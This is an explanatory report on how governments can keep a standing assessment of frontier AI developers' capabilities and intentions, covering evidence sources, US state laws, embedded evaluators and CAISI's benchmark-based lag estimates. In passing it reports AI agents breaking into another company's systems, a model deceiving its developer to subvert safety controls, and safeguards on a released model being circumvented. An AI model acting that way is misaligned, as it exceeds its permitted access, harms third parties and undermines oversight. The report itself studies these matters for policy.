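# Continuous assessment of what frontier AI developers can do and what they intend

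## What a standing assessment of AI developers is for

A standing assessment is a written set of judgements that its authors keep current, dating and explaining each change. Governments have long commissioned such papers on foreign armies and weapons programmes. This assessment covers frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. Whenever officials open it, they should find the best available answer on what each developer can do and intends to do. The state bodies that do this work are new. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre in October 2026, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test the models.

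A standing assessment is needed because governments do not build the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, opens by asking what Washington would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as able as the top 1 percent of humans. Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND, had worked out the five problems in a paper with his colleague Joel Predd. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most valuable work. First, AGI might suddenly yield a decisive weapon, such as a cyber capability strong enough for a crippling first strike. Second, it might shift the balance of power between states as their militaries adopt it. Third, it might help non-experts build dangerous weapons.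 Fourth, it might behave with enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right. Fifth, the race to build it might set off a conflict.

The testimony is an argument for preparing for these possibilities, but it isn't evidence that any of them is near. Mitre wanted officials to understand the current state of the technology, and he wanted plans ready for a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. His advice depends on somebody keeping watch, because such plans are of little use if nobody can tell when to carry them out.

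### How it differs from a test, a forecast and an audit

A model evaluation tests one system, at one time, under stated conditions. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to track changes. They used facial recognition as an example. In 2018, a project called Gender Shades did a single audit of commercial systems from five companies and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later, the US standards institute NIST tested more than a hundred systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to make such occasional audits continuous.

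A standing assessment needs that stream and also information it leaves out. Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test only what any customer could buy, and they explicitly did not ask for privileged access to company secrets. Clark worked at Anthropic, a developer with an obvious interest in that limit. Their scheme would miss any model that a company has trained and kept to itself.

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to a future event. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the forecasts of AGI for RAND and found them very sensitive to definitions. In one large survey of AI researchers the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047; for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Nobody can yet score such dates, because AGI has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues add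 a complaint that officials will recognise: hearing that an event has a 20 percent chance does not help someone who wants to know whether a given policy would change the 20. (Language models from three of the leading developers did most of the drafting of that report, with people directing and checking, which is worth knowing about a document on how far to trust claims about AI.)

A standing assessment also contains forecasts, but most are short-term, concern named developers, and can be checked while their authors are still in their jobs. Much of the assessment is about the present, such as whether a company already has a system that it is not showing anyone.

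A safety audit compares a developer's conduct with a rule, which may be a statute, a technical standard or the company's own published policy. An auditor needs such a rule and usually needs the company to grant access, but an assessor may have neither. A developer could also pass every audit and still be a few months from a system that upsets the military balance, since the audit rules may not cover that.

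### Capability, intention and Singer's formula

Capability means what a developer's systems, released or not, can do when someone tries to get the most out of them. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI and International Security* that newer models can spend extra computing power on reasoning before they reply, and that many tasks that are impossible for a model at low effort become possible at high effort. A poor test result may therefore only mean that the tester stopped early.

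Intention means what the people who control a developer plan to do, and what they would do under stated conditions. Whether an AI system itself has anything like goals is a separate question, which belongs in the assessment of how the system might misbehave.

Intelligence analysts have paired the two terms for decades, often in the form of a multiplication. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer:

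perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer multiplied estimated capability by estimated intent, so the perceived threat is zero if either is zero, as with an enemy that has no weapons or a friend that has many. He was writing about disarmament and wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat fell away through a change in intent instead, when the Soviet Union collapsed. Because the formula describes a perception based on two estimates, the actual danger may be larger or smaller.

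Applied to an AI developer, the formula leaves out unintended harm. If a company's leaders wish nobody any harm, estimated intent is zero, and so is the threat, however powerful the company's systems become. Yet Whittlestone and Clark list several ways a system can do damage its makers never wanted: it behaves unexpectedly in a new setting, other people misuse it, or it treats some groups worse than others. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, made a similar point in October 2025, when he said that AI may never "want" to do us harm but that ignoring its potential to do so would be reckless, as the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *Șeful MI5 avertizează*. He went further a year later, listing risks "posed by AI itself" alongside those of misuse by human adversaries, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

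A rough repair, which is not Singer's, is to put a second term beside intent:

threat = capability × (intent + propensity to unintended harm)

Even if a developer intends no harm, the threat grows with its capability unless the developer becomes more careful at the same pace. Intent still counts in the calculation, but differently than it did in 1958. The useful questions about a commercial laboratory are how much risk its managers accept, what they would do if they found a fault, and who could overrule them. An assessor will seldom need to ask whether the managers are hostile.

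Multiplying capability by intent also treats the two as independent. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"* (Saperstein, 1994) described one family of models for the growth of armaments and another for how relations between nations improve and worsen. In practice, capability and intent affect each other. For example, a company with no plan to automate its research may form one within a week of discovering that machines can do the work.

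### The developers at the end of 2026

The frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Chinese companies closest to them include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. All of them are businesses, but intelligence agencies developed their methods to study foreign states' weapons programmes, which are entirely secret and have a chain of command and a budget line.

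Some early proposals for assessing AI still focused on foreign adversaries. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, called for more technical intelligence on adversaries' capabilities and intentions. The Special Competitive Studies Project, in its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community*, proposed regular "net assessments", which compare a country's own technology with its rivals'. That is closer to what is needed. But a government may have as much reason to worry about a laboratory in San Francisco as about one in Hangzhou, and an agency with a mandate to watch foreign armies may have no legal authority to watch the laboratory in San Francisco.

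Part of the assessment is much easier because developers sell their models openly. Anyone with a payment card can test a commercial model, whereas air forces don't let rivals test their new bombers. But this openness can also mislead, because a bank and a military general staff can use the same model. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so outsiders can't gauge military AI the way they gauge a nuclear arsenal by counting missile silos.

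The least familiar difference is that the developer may not know the answer either, in which case spying on it would not reveal the answer. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, describe "deep technical uncertainty" about what AI will be able to do. They say states will depend on the laboratories for better information, much as Cold War strategists depended on nuclear scientists. A company has reasons to say this, since the dependence gives it influence, but the technical point about effort and reasoning does not rely on the company's word.

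### Four questions and the decisions that hang on them

The usual measure of how far one AI developer trails another is the capability lag, the number of months between one developer reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it. A government uses this figure to choose between holding a rival back, chiefly through export controls on chips, and speeding up its own side. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that the estimate can easily be wrong. It says there is evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress, and that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 set off a panic. Several analysts concluded from R1 that the United States should tighten controls rather than race harder. The lag alone therefore does not settle the choice, but a government that misjudges the lag by a year will probably choose badly.

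One purpose of a standing assessment is to find out whether a developer holds a stronger system than it has released, because that affects what a government has to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats deployed systems as fairly easy to gauge, since outsiders can use them and watch their economic effects. For secret systems, it looks to leaks, whistleblowers, interviews and spies. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a threshold of computing power and monitor the large data centres where such runs take place. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to frontier development, but his arithmetic does not depend on that position. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model takes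 a few. Once a dangerous model exists, even if it is unreleased, states would therefore have to find and monitor small clusters as well as large data centres.

A government needs to know whether a developer would stop if its own tests showed danger. If it would, the government can leave that decision to the company. If it would not, or would only while competitors also stopped, the government needs its own way to stop the company, and has to build it before it is needed. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Barnett similarly argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. An executive's sincere promise to stop is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because she will be under different pressures when she has to keep it.

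A standing assessment helps a government decide when to switch to its short-notice plans. Sarma and colleagues say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is whether a developer has automated most of its own research. They suggest that planners revise any plan that assumes a long wait if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. Restrictions may also stop working at about that point because, as Barnett observes, rules aimed at human researchers do much less once AI systems can do the research.

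A mistake on this last question could do great harm in either direction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival over its AI programme, among them that the attack might fail. But it allows that a state might risk nuclear war rather than let the rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's systems were clearly in an "intelligence explosion", with each generation of AI speeding up work on the next. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. A false alarm in an assessment could therefore help cause the war that the assessment was meant to prevent. Sarah Kreps sees a greater danger in a long period of ambiguity, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and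 intentions. If she is right, an accurate assessment that both sides trust would reduce some of that danger by making them less uncertain about each other.

### From question to score

The assessment runs in a cycle, and research automation illustrates each step. The first step is to make the question precise. Nobody can answer whether AI systems do most of the research until "most" is defined by tasks, hours of staff time, or money, and the 50 percent trigger of Sarma and colleagues doesn't specify which. Assessors might settle on the share of research tasks that AI systems complete without a person stepping in, weighted by the hours a skilled person would need. Other definitions are defensible, but assessors have to pick one and keep it so that figures can be compared from year to year.

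As evidence, Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone, scores on privately held tests, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They admit that outsiders working from indirect signs will do far worse than the laboratories could from the inside, and that each laboratory has reasons not to share what it finds.

Judgement is the step from the evidence to a belief. Suppose the assessors start at a 20 percent chance that a certain developer has passed the halfway mark, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then learn that the company has stopped hiring junior researchers while its spending on experiments keeps rising. They think a company that has automated most of its research is three times as likely to do this as one that has not. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio of three gives 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. People will argue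 about the ratio rather than the arithmetic, since a company might also stop hiring to look lean before a share sale.

The authors then write the result as a key judgement, a numbered conclusion that later events can show to be right or wrong. In this invented case, it might read: "There is about a 43 percent chance that AI systems already complete more than half of this developer's research tasks, weighted by hours. Our confidence is low, because most of the evidence comes from the company." Readers need both the probability and the confidence level, which are separate statements.

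The assessors revise a figure whenever new evidence would change it, which in this field means well before the next annual report. They record the old figure, the new one, the date and the reason. Sarma and colleagues advise naming some triggers for revision in advance, which helps because people who have defended a judgement for six months are bad at telling whether the latest news overturns it.

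The last step is to score the judgement, if the company later discloses enough to settle the matter. The assessors take the difference between their probability and the outcome, coded 1 for true and 0 for false, and square it. Lower scores are better. A judgement of 43 percent scores about 0.32 if the claim was true and 0.18 if it was false, while someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 each time. One score proves little, but the average over many judgements, known as the Brier score, gives an official some reason to trust or discount the next paper. The question of whether a developer would stop if its tests showed danger is harder to score than the others, because the judgement can't be checked if the tests never show danger or if nobody outside hears that they did.

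## Where the evidence about developers comes from

Outsiders learn about a frontier developer from its products, its publications, the reports it must give governments, the people who work there, and its spending and electricity use. The developer controls most of this evidence, and most of it comes late. For each source, an assessor has to know who could have influenced the evidence and how old it is when it arrives.

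### Models, system cards and papers

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, gives the cleanest evidence. An agency can run it on its own machines for as long as it likes, remove the safeguards, and not tell the developer. A paid model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can see the questions and alter the model between tests. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that AI systems are not static products, so a regulator who has tested one has to keep testing it. Either kind of model is usually weeks or months old when customers get it, and the developer may have something better in-house, so tests of released models show only the minimum the developer can do.

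A released model can turn out to be more capable than it looked. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government would detect an AI emergency. In one of its scenarios, a company releases a model's weights after the safeguards hold up in its own tests. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around them, and the model helps people make biological weapons. The scenario is hypothetical, but it is a good reason to retest old models with new techniques.

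Developers publish a system card with most major releases, describing their own tests of the model. Many also have a safety framework, which sets out what they will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. These documents show which dangers a company is thinking about, and the framework is often its fullest public statement on whether it would stop if a model became too dangerous. But companies write both documents about themselves, and outsiders can rarely check them.

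METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and coarse questions, and partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's conclusion may still be right. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also says that the report relies substantially on evidence the public cannot see, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but an ordinary reader would have had to take it on trust.

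Research papers used to fill some of these gaps. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to analyze these papers themselves by counting them by field and country, tracking scores on standard tests, and estimating how much computing power and money each result had taken. They thought that inputs such as computing power and data might sometimes give earlier warning than performance does. The method works less well now that the leading companies have largely stopped describing how they train their models. Governments have adopted about half of the proposal. UK AISI and CAISI test models, some of them before release, which is more than Whittlestone and Clark asked for, but universities and nonprofits still do most of the counting.

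Job advertisements appear early, because a company recruits before it builds, but they are weak evidence. The company may never fill the post, or it may mainly want investors to see the advertisement. The movements of well-known people are stronger evidence. Barnett points out that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

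### What the law compels

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, present it as an answer to an "evidence dilemma": a legislature that acts early may entrench bad rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed, so the state first makes companies produce evidence. (People who worked on that Carnegie Endowment report have since moved to Anthropic, to OpenAI, and to the California office that receives the companies' reports.)

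California's frontier AI law covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These large developers must publish a safety framework and, before each new model, a report on its capabilities and limits. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are the most valuable to an assessor because they can cover systems the public has never seen.

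New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern with shorter deadlines. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York also requires developers to register and provide corporate information, and lets regulators write detailed rules. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* give the Illinois penalties and the offices that receive the reports. The source for New York's start date is an April 2026 article on Mondaq, a legal news site.

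| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from January 2028 |
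| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Main source | National Law Review | Future of Privacy Forum | Latham & Watkins |

At the end of 2026, only California's law is in force. Illinois will receive its first quarterly risk summaries in 2028, and its first public report on incidents is due in January 2029, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026). If AI keeps improving at its current rate, that report will describe systems that are no longer in use.

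California's reports have their own weaknesses. The summaries are confidential, so an agency outside the state government would need California's cooperation to read them. A developer can also propose a slower timetable for submitting them. While the law was still a bill, staff of the California Assembly (2025) observed that it set no particular standards for what developers publish. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but the law does not define "discover", and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define it themselves. The maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties.

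The definition of an incident is also narrow. According to National Law Review's summary, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception counts if the model uses it against its own developer to subvert safety controls. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may not count as either. OpenAI's agents did roughly this in July 2026 to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI asked California the next month to require monitoring of models for such conduct during training and evaluation.

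The European Union can ask about a concern as soon as it arises, whereas California has to wait for a quarterly summary. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from companies that provide general-purpose models, and Article 92 lets it test the models itself if that information is not enough. But the Commission has to state the purpose of each request, and that purpose is checking compliance with the Act. It would be hard to justify a question about how far one company trails another on those grounds.

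None of the three American laws requires developers to report a dangerous capability simply because they have found one. A 2024 proposal would have required this, borrowing from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. A coordinator inside the US government would receive reports of dangerous capabilities from developers and outside researchers, and would pass the serious ones to whichever agency could prepare a defence. For instance, if a new model could find holes in the software that runs power stations, the energy authorities would hear about it in time to patch them. Congress has not created such a coordinator. California's quarterly summaries come closest to the idea, but they go to an emergency office that has no duty to arrange a defence.

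### Testers inside the companies

Government testing before release gives officials their earliest direct look at a model. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies granted this access voluntarily and might not show the testing institutes their most advanced internal systems. The state laws have not changed this. President Trump cancelled a plan for federal vetting of frontier models in May 2026, according to *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, an article on the minor news site Developments Today. Companies can still decide which version to hand over and for how long, so a reassuring result may come from an unfinished model or a hurried test.

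Wasil and colleagues also wanted the government to place inspectors inside AI companies, as it does at nuclear plants. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

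This arrangement is the closest thing yet to a resident inspector, but the inspectors work for a charity, and a government may see only what they publish. The inspectors may also miss a lot. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. Those details are among the most useful for judging how far ahead a company is, so METR's reports may contain a good deal about danger but little about the size of a lead.

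Evaluators embedded at AI developers learn things before their readers do. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, and its *Featured Research* page dates the public report to May 19. Two months is quick for an official inquiry, but a successor to a leading model can appear in that time. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, though they had no editorial control over the report.

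Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not build their own monitoring, the private sector would probably fund schemes that served narrow commercial interests. That is partly true now. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR does not fit the prediction well, because it accepts no payment for its reviews and has publicly found against Anthropic. However, several companies give METR access and free use of their models, and they could withdraw both.

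### What the staff know

Researchers at a developer are often the first to notice that a model can do something alarming. Wasil and colleagues therefore proposed that a government agency interview staff at the top three to five developers regularly, perhaps every month. The interviewers would ask about the most impressive capabilities, how much AI was speeding up research, and whether the company took safety seriously. Inspectors in aviation and nuclear power already hold interviews like these. The proposal also addressed a gap in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report the results of formal safety tests. If an engineer found the same capability during ordinary work, the company did not have to tell anyone. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

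Regular interviews with staff would address the question about research automation directly and might give months of notice, but none of the three state laws provides for them. METR has done some privately, interviewing key employees for its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report. In October 2026 it proposed that every developer let evaluators interview staff in private. Privacy matters because staff answer differently when a manager is in the room. Even honest staff know only their own part of the company, and they may misjudge how much AI is helping them, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey implies.

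Whistleblowers can disclose information that managers would not approve for release. Ordinary legal protections cover reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California's SB 53 also protects some employees who disclose catastrophic risks, though Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. That also weakens enforcement of the rest of the law, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued would depend on press reports, tips from insiders and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

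Fear can keep employees from speaking to outsiders even when a statute protects them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this account and said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Either way, an assessor should expect fewer tips from OpenAI employees for a while, and should not treat the drop as a sign that the company has fewer problems.

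### Accounts, buildings and chips

Stock-market filings are useful because a company can get into legal trouble for lying in them. Large American listed companies file accounts within about six weeks of the end of each quarter. The accounts show how much a group spends on data centres and equipment, but Alphabet and Meta don't have to say how much of that went on one model. Unlisted companies file far less. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* mentions that some of the leading developers may soon sell shares to the public. A prospectus would then be one of the most informative documents an assessor has had about them, although it would also be meant to persuade people to buy shares.

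Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images show the walls going up and the cooling equipment arriving, often a year or more before the site is used for training, and applications for power connections or backup generators may state the planned capacity. Analysts therefore get early notice of how much computing power a developer will have. They can't tell from this evidence how the developer will use it, because a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains a new model. The company may also never finish a site for which it has a permit.

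Chip shipments are useful evidence because few factories make advanced AI chips, and Barnett adds that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so any estimate based on trade data will be too low for a country that smuggles in many of them. Under the 2023 executive order, companies also had to tell the US government where their large computing clusters were. With the order gone, American officials may have to look for some American data centres the same way they look for Chinese ones.

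### Foreign and domestic developers

A government can order a domestic company to hand over documents, fine it for false statements, protect its whistleblowers and put inspectors in its offices. It lacks these powers abroad. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, opened an industry-wide inquiry into American AI laboratories in 2026, but it couldn't do the same to a company in Hangzhou that does no business in the United States.

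A government can spy on foreign developers, which may reveal things that no company would put in a report, such as what the managers said to each other after a bad test. The law usually limits such spying on domestic firms, and agencies can't count on good access abroad. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world in which rival states watch each other's AI projects and threaten to sabotage them. For that to work, the projects would need enough security to stop terrorists but not so much that the rival state couldn't see in. A developer that protects its model well against theft will also become harder for foreign governments to understand.

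Several leading Chinese developers have released their models' weights, so an American agency can remove the safeguards and test the models' full capabilities without asking anyone. It needs the company's agreement to do the same with a closed model made in San Francisco. The agency may therefore know more about the limits of the Chinese model than of the American one, but less about what the Chinese company is training next. State programmes are even harder to assess. Barnett notes that a government unwilling to let inspectors into its military data centres may also refuse them access to classified research, so its rivals could not confirm that no such research exists.

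### Selective disclosure and concealment

A developer rarely needs to lie to give a favorable picture of its model. It can publish the tests on which the model did well, describe a danger in general terms, or ask an evaluator to cut a paragraph. Reuters reported that as recently as October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, although the heads of both companies had promised the opposite in September. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. As one person familiar with such talks pointed out, the information a company wants to protect may be what shows how risky a model is.

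Repetition makes selective disclosure more persuasive than it should be. Suppose an assessor starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a developer has no stronger system in reserve. The developer then makes this claim in a system card, a blog post and an interview with its chief executive. She thinks each statement is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If she counts them as three separate pieces of evidence, the odds rise eightfold to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. But if all three came from the same press office, they are one piece of evidence, and the odds are only 1 to 2, or 33 percent. A source is independent if the developer could not have written, edited or forbidden it.

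The Hugging Face break-in shows that such a source can inform the public before the developer can. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, 2026. According to its technical report, OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. If an official had telephoned OpenAI during those four days, the company could not have given this information even by answering honestly. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, then examined the agents' behaviour and published their findings in late August. Hugging Face could raise the alarm because the agents had attacked its computers. If they had misbehaved only inside OpenAI's network, all the evidence would have been there, and outsiders would have depended on the company, an embedded evaluator or a member of staff to find and disclose it.

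## Measuring what released models can do

Outsiders test a released model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and counting the tasks it solves. Converting those counts into a capability lag takes several more steps, which CAISI has published along with results for a series of Chinese models. In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

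### From test scores to months

CAISI borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to work out how able their students are and how hard their questions are. AI models take the place of the students, and benchmark tasks take the place of the questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

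p = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model succeeds half the time when capability equals difficulty, because the difference is zero, and nearly always when capability is well above difficulty.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI estimates them together from a table of results, which covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks for the V4 report. A task that only the best models solve gets a high difficulty estimate, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high capability estimate.

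CAISI gives equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It divides each domain's weight equally among the benchmarks in that domain. CAISI tested V4 on three mathematics benchmarks but only one abstract reasoning benchmark, so the reasoning benchmark counted three times as much as each mathematics benchmark.

CAISI then puts the capabilities on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). For each country, it fits a straight line to the scores and release dates of the models that scored higher than any earlier model from that country. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the lines start at the release of OpenAI's o1, when the best models began to reason at length before answering. The lag is the horizontal distance between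 the two lines, or how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have now reached.

V4 scored 800 ± 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260 ± 28. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93 percent. On a harder task that V4 solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 percent of the time.

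Gaps in the published scores look smaller than this. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. The gaps look smaller partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 solves half the tasks in some benchmark 90 percent of the time and the other half 2 percent of the time, for an average of 46 percent. A model with 14 times the odds on every task would solve the easy half 99 percent of the time and the hard half 22 percent of the time, for an average of only 61 percent.

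CAISI dated V4's level by comparing it with GPT-5, which performed about as well and came out about eight months earlier, in August 2025. If GPT-5 stood near 800 points, American models gained roughly 460 points between August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.5 in late April 2026. That is about 54 points a month, so V4's margin of 28 points equals only about two weeks in either direction. But the margin applies to this set of tests, and a different set could shift the estimated date by months.

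### Five evaluations in ten months

In its first evaluation of this kind, published in September 2025, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American models on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1. There was almost no gap on tests of general knowledge such as MMLU-Pro, where V3.1 scored 89.0 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 90.2 percent.

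CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It judged the model the most capable from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair faults in real software, against 54.8 percent for V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, both models scored 40.0 percent, far below GPT-5's 73.5 percent. But "modest" doesn't describe every result in CAISI's table. On CVE-Bench, another cyber test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 percent against V3.1's 36.7 percent, and it narrowly beat GPT-5 in one mathematics contest.

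V4 Pro came next, with its eight-month lag. It did almost as well as GPT-5.5 in mathematics and fell short mainly on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in a different programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, the scores were 32 and 71 percent, but CAISI had run V4 on only some of the challenges and estimated the rest. V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

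In July 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on June 16. CAISI (2026) found its overall capabilities comparable to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These release dates put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and a little over four months behind in cyber.

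Some of the two-month gain that these figures imply for China may come from a change of tests. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests, and added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 was only slightly better than V4 on most of the tests that both models took. On PortBench it scored 41.7 percent to V4's 43.8 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

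Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and Axios covered it under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and Fable 5 on 12.

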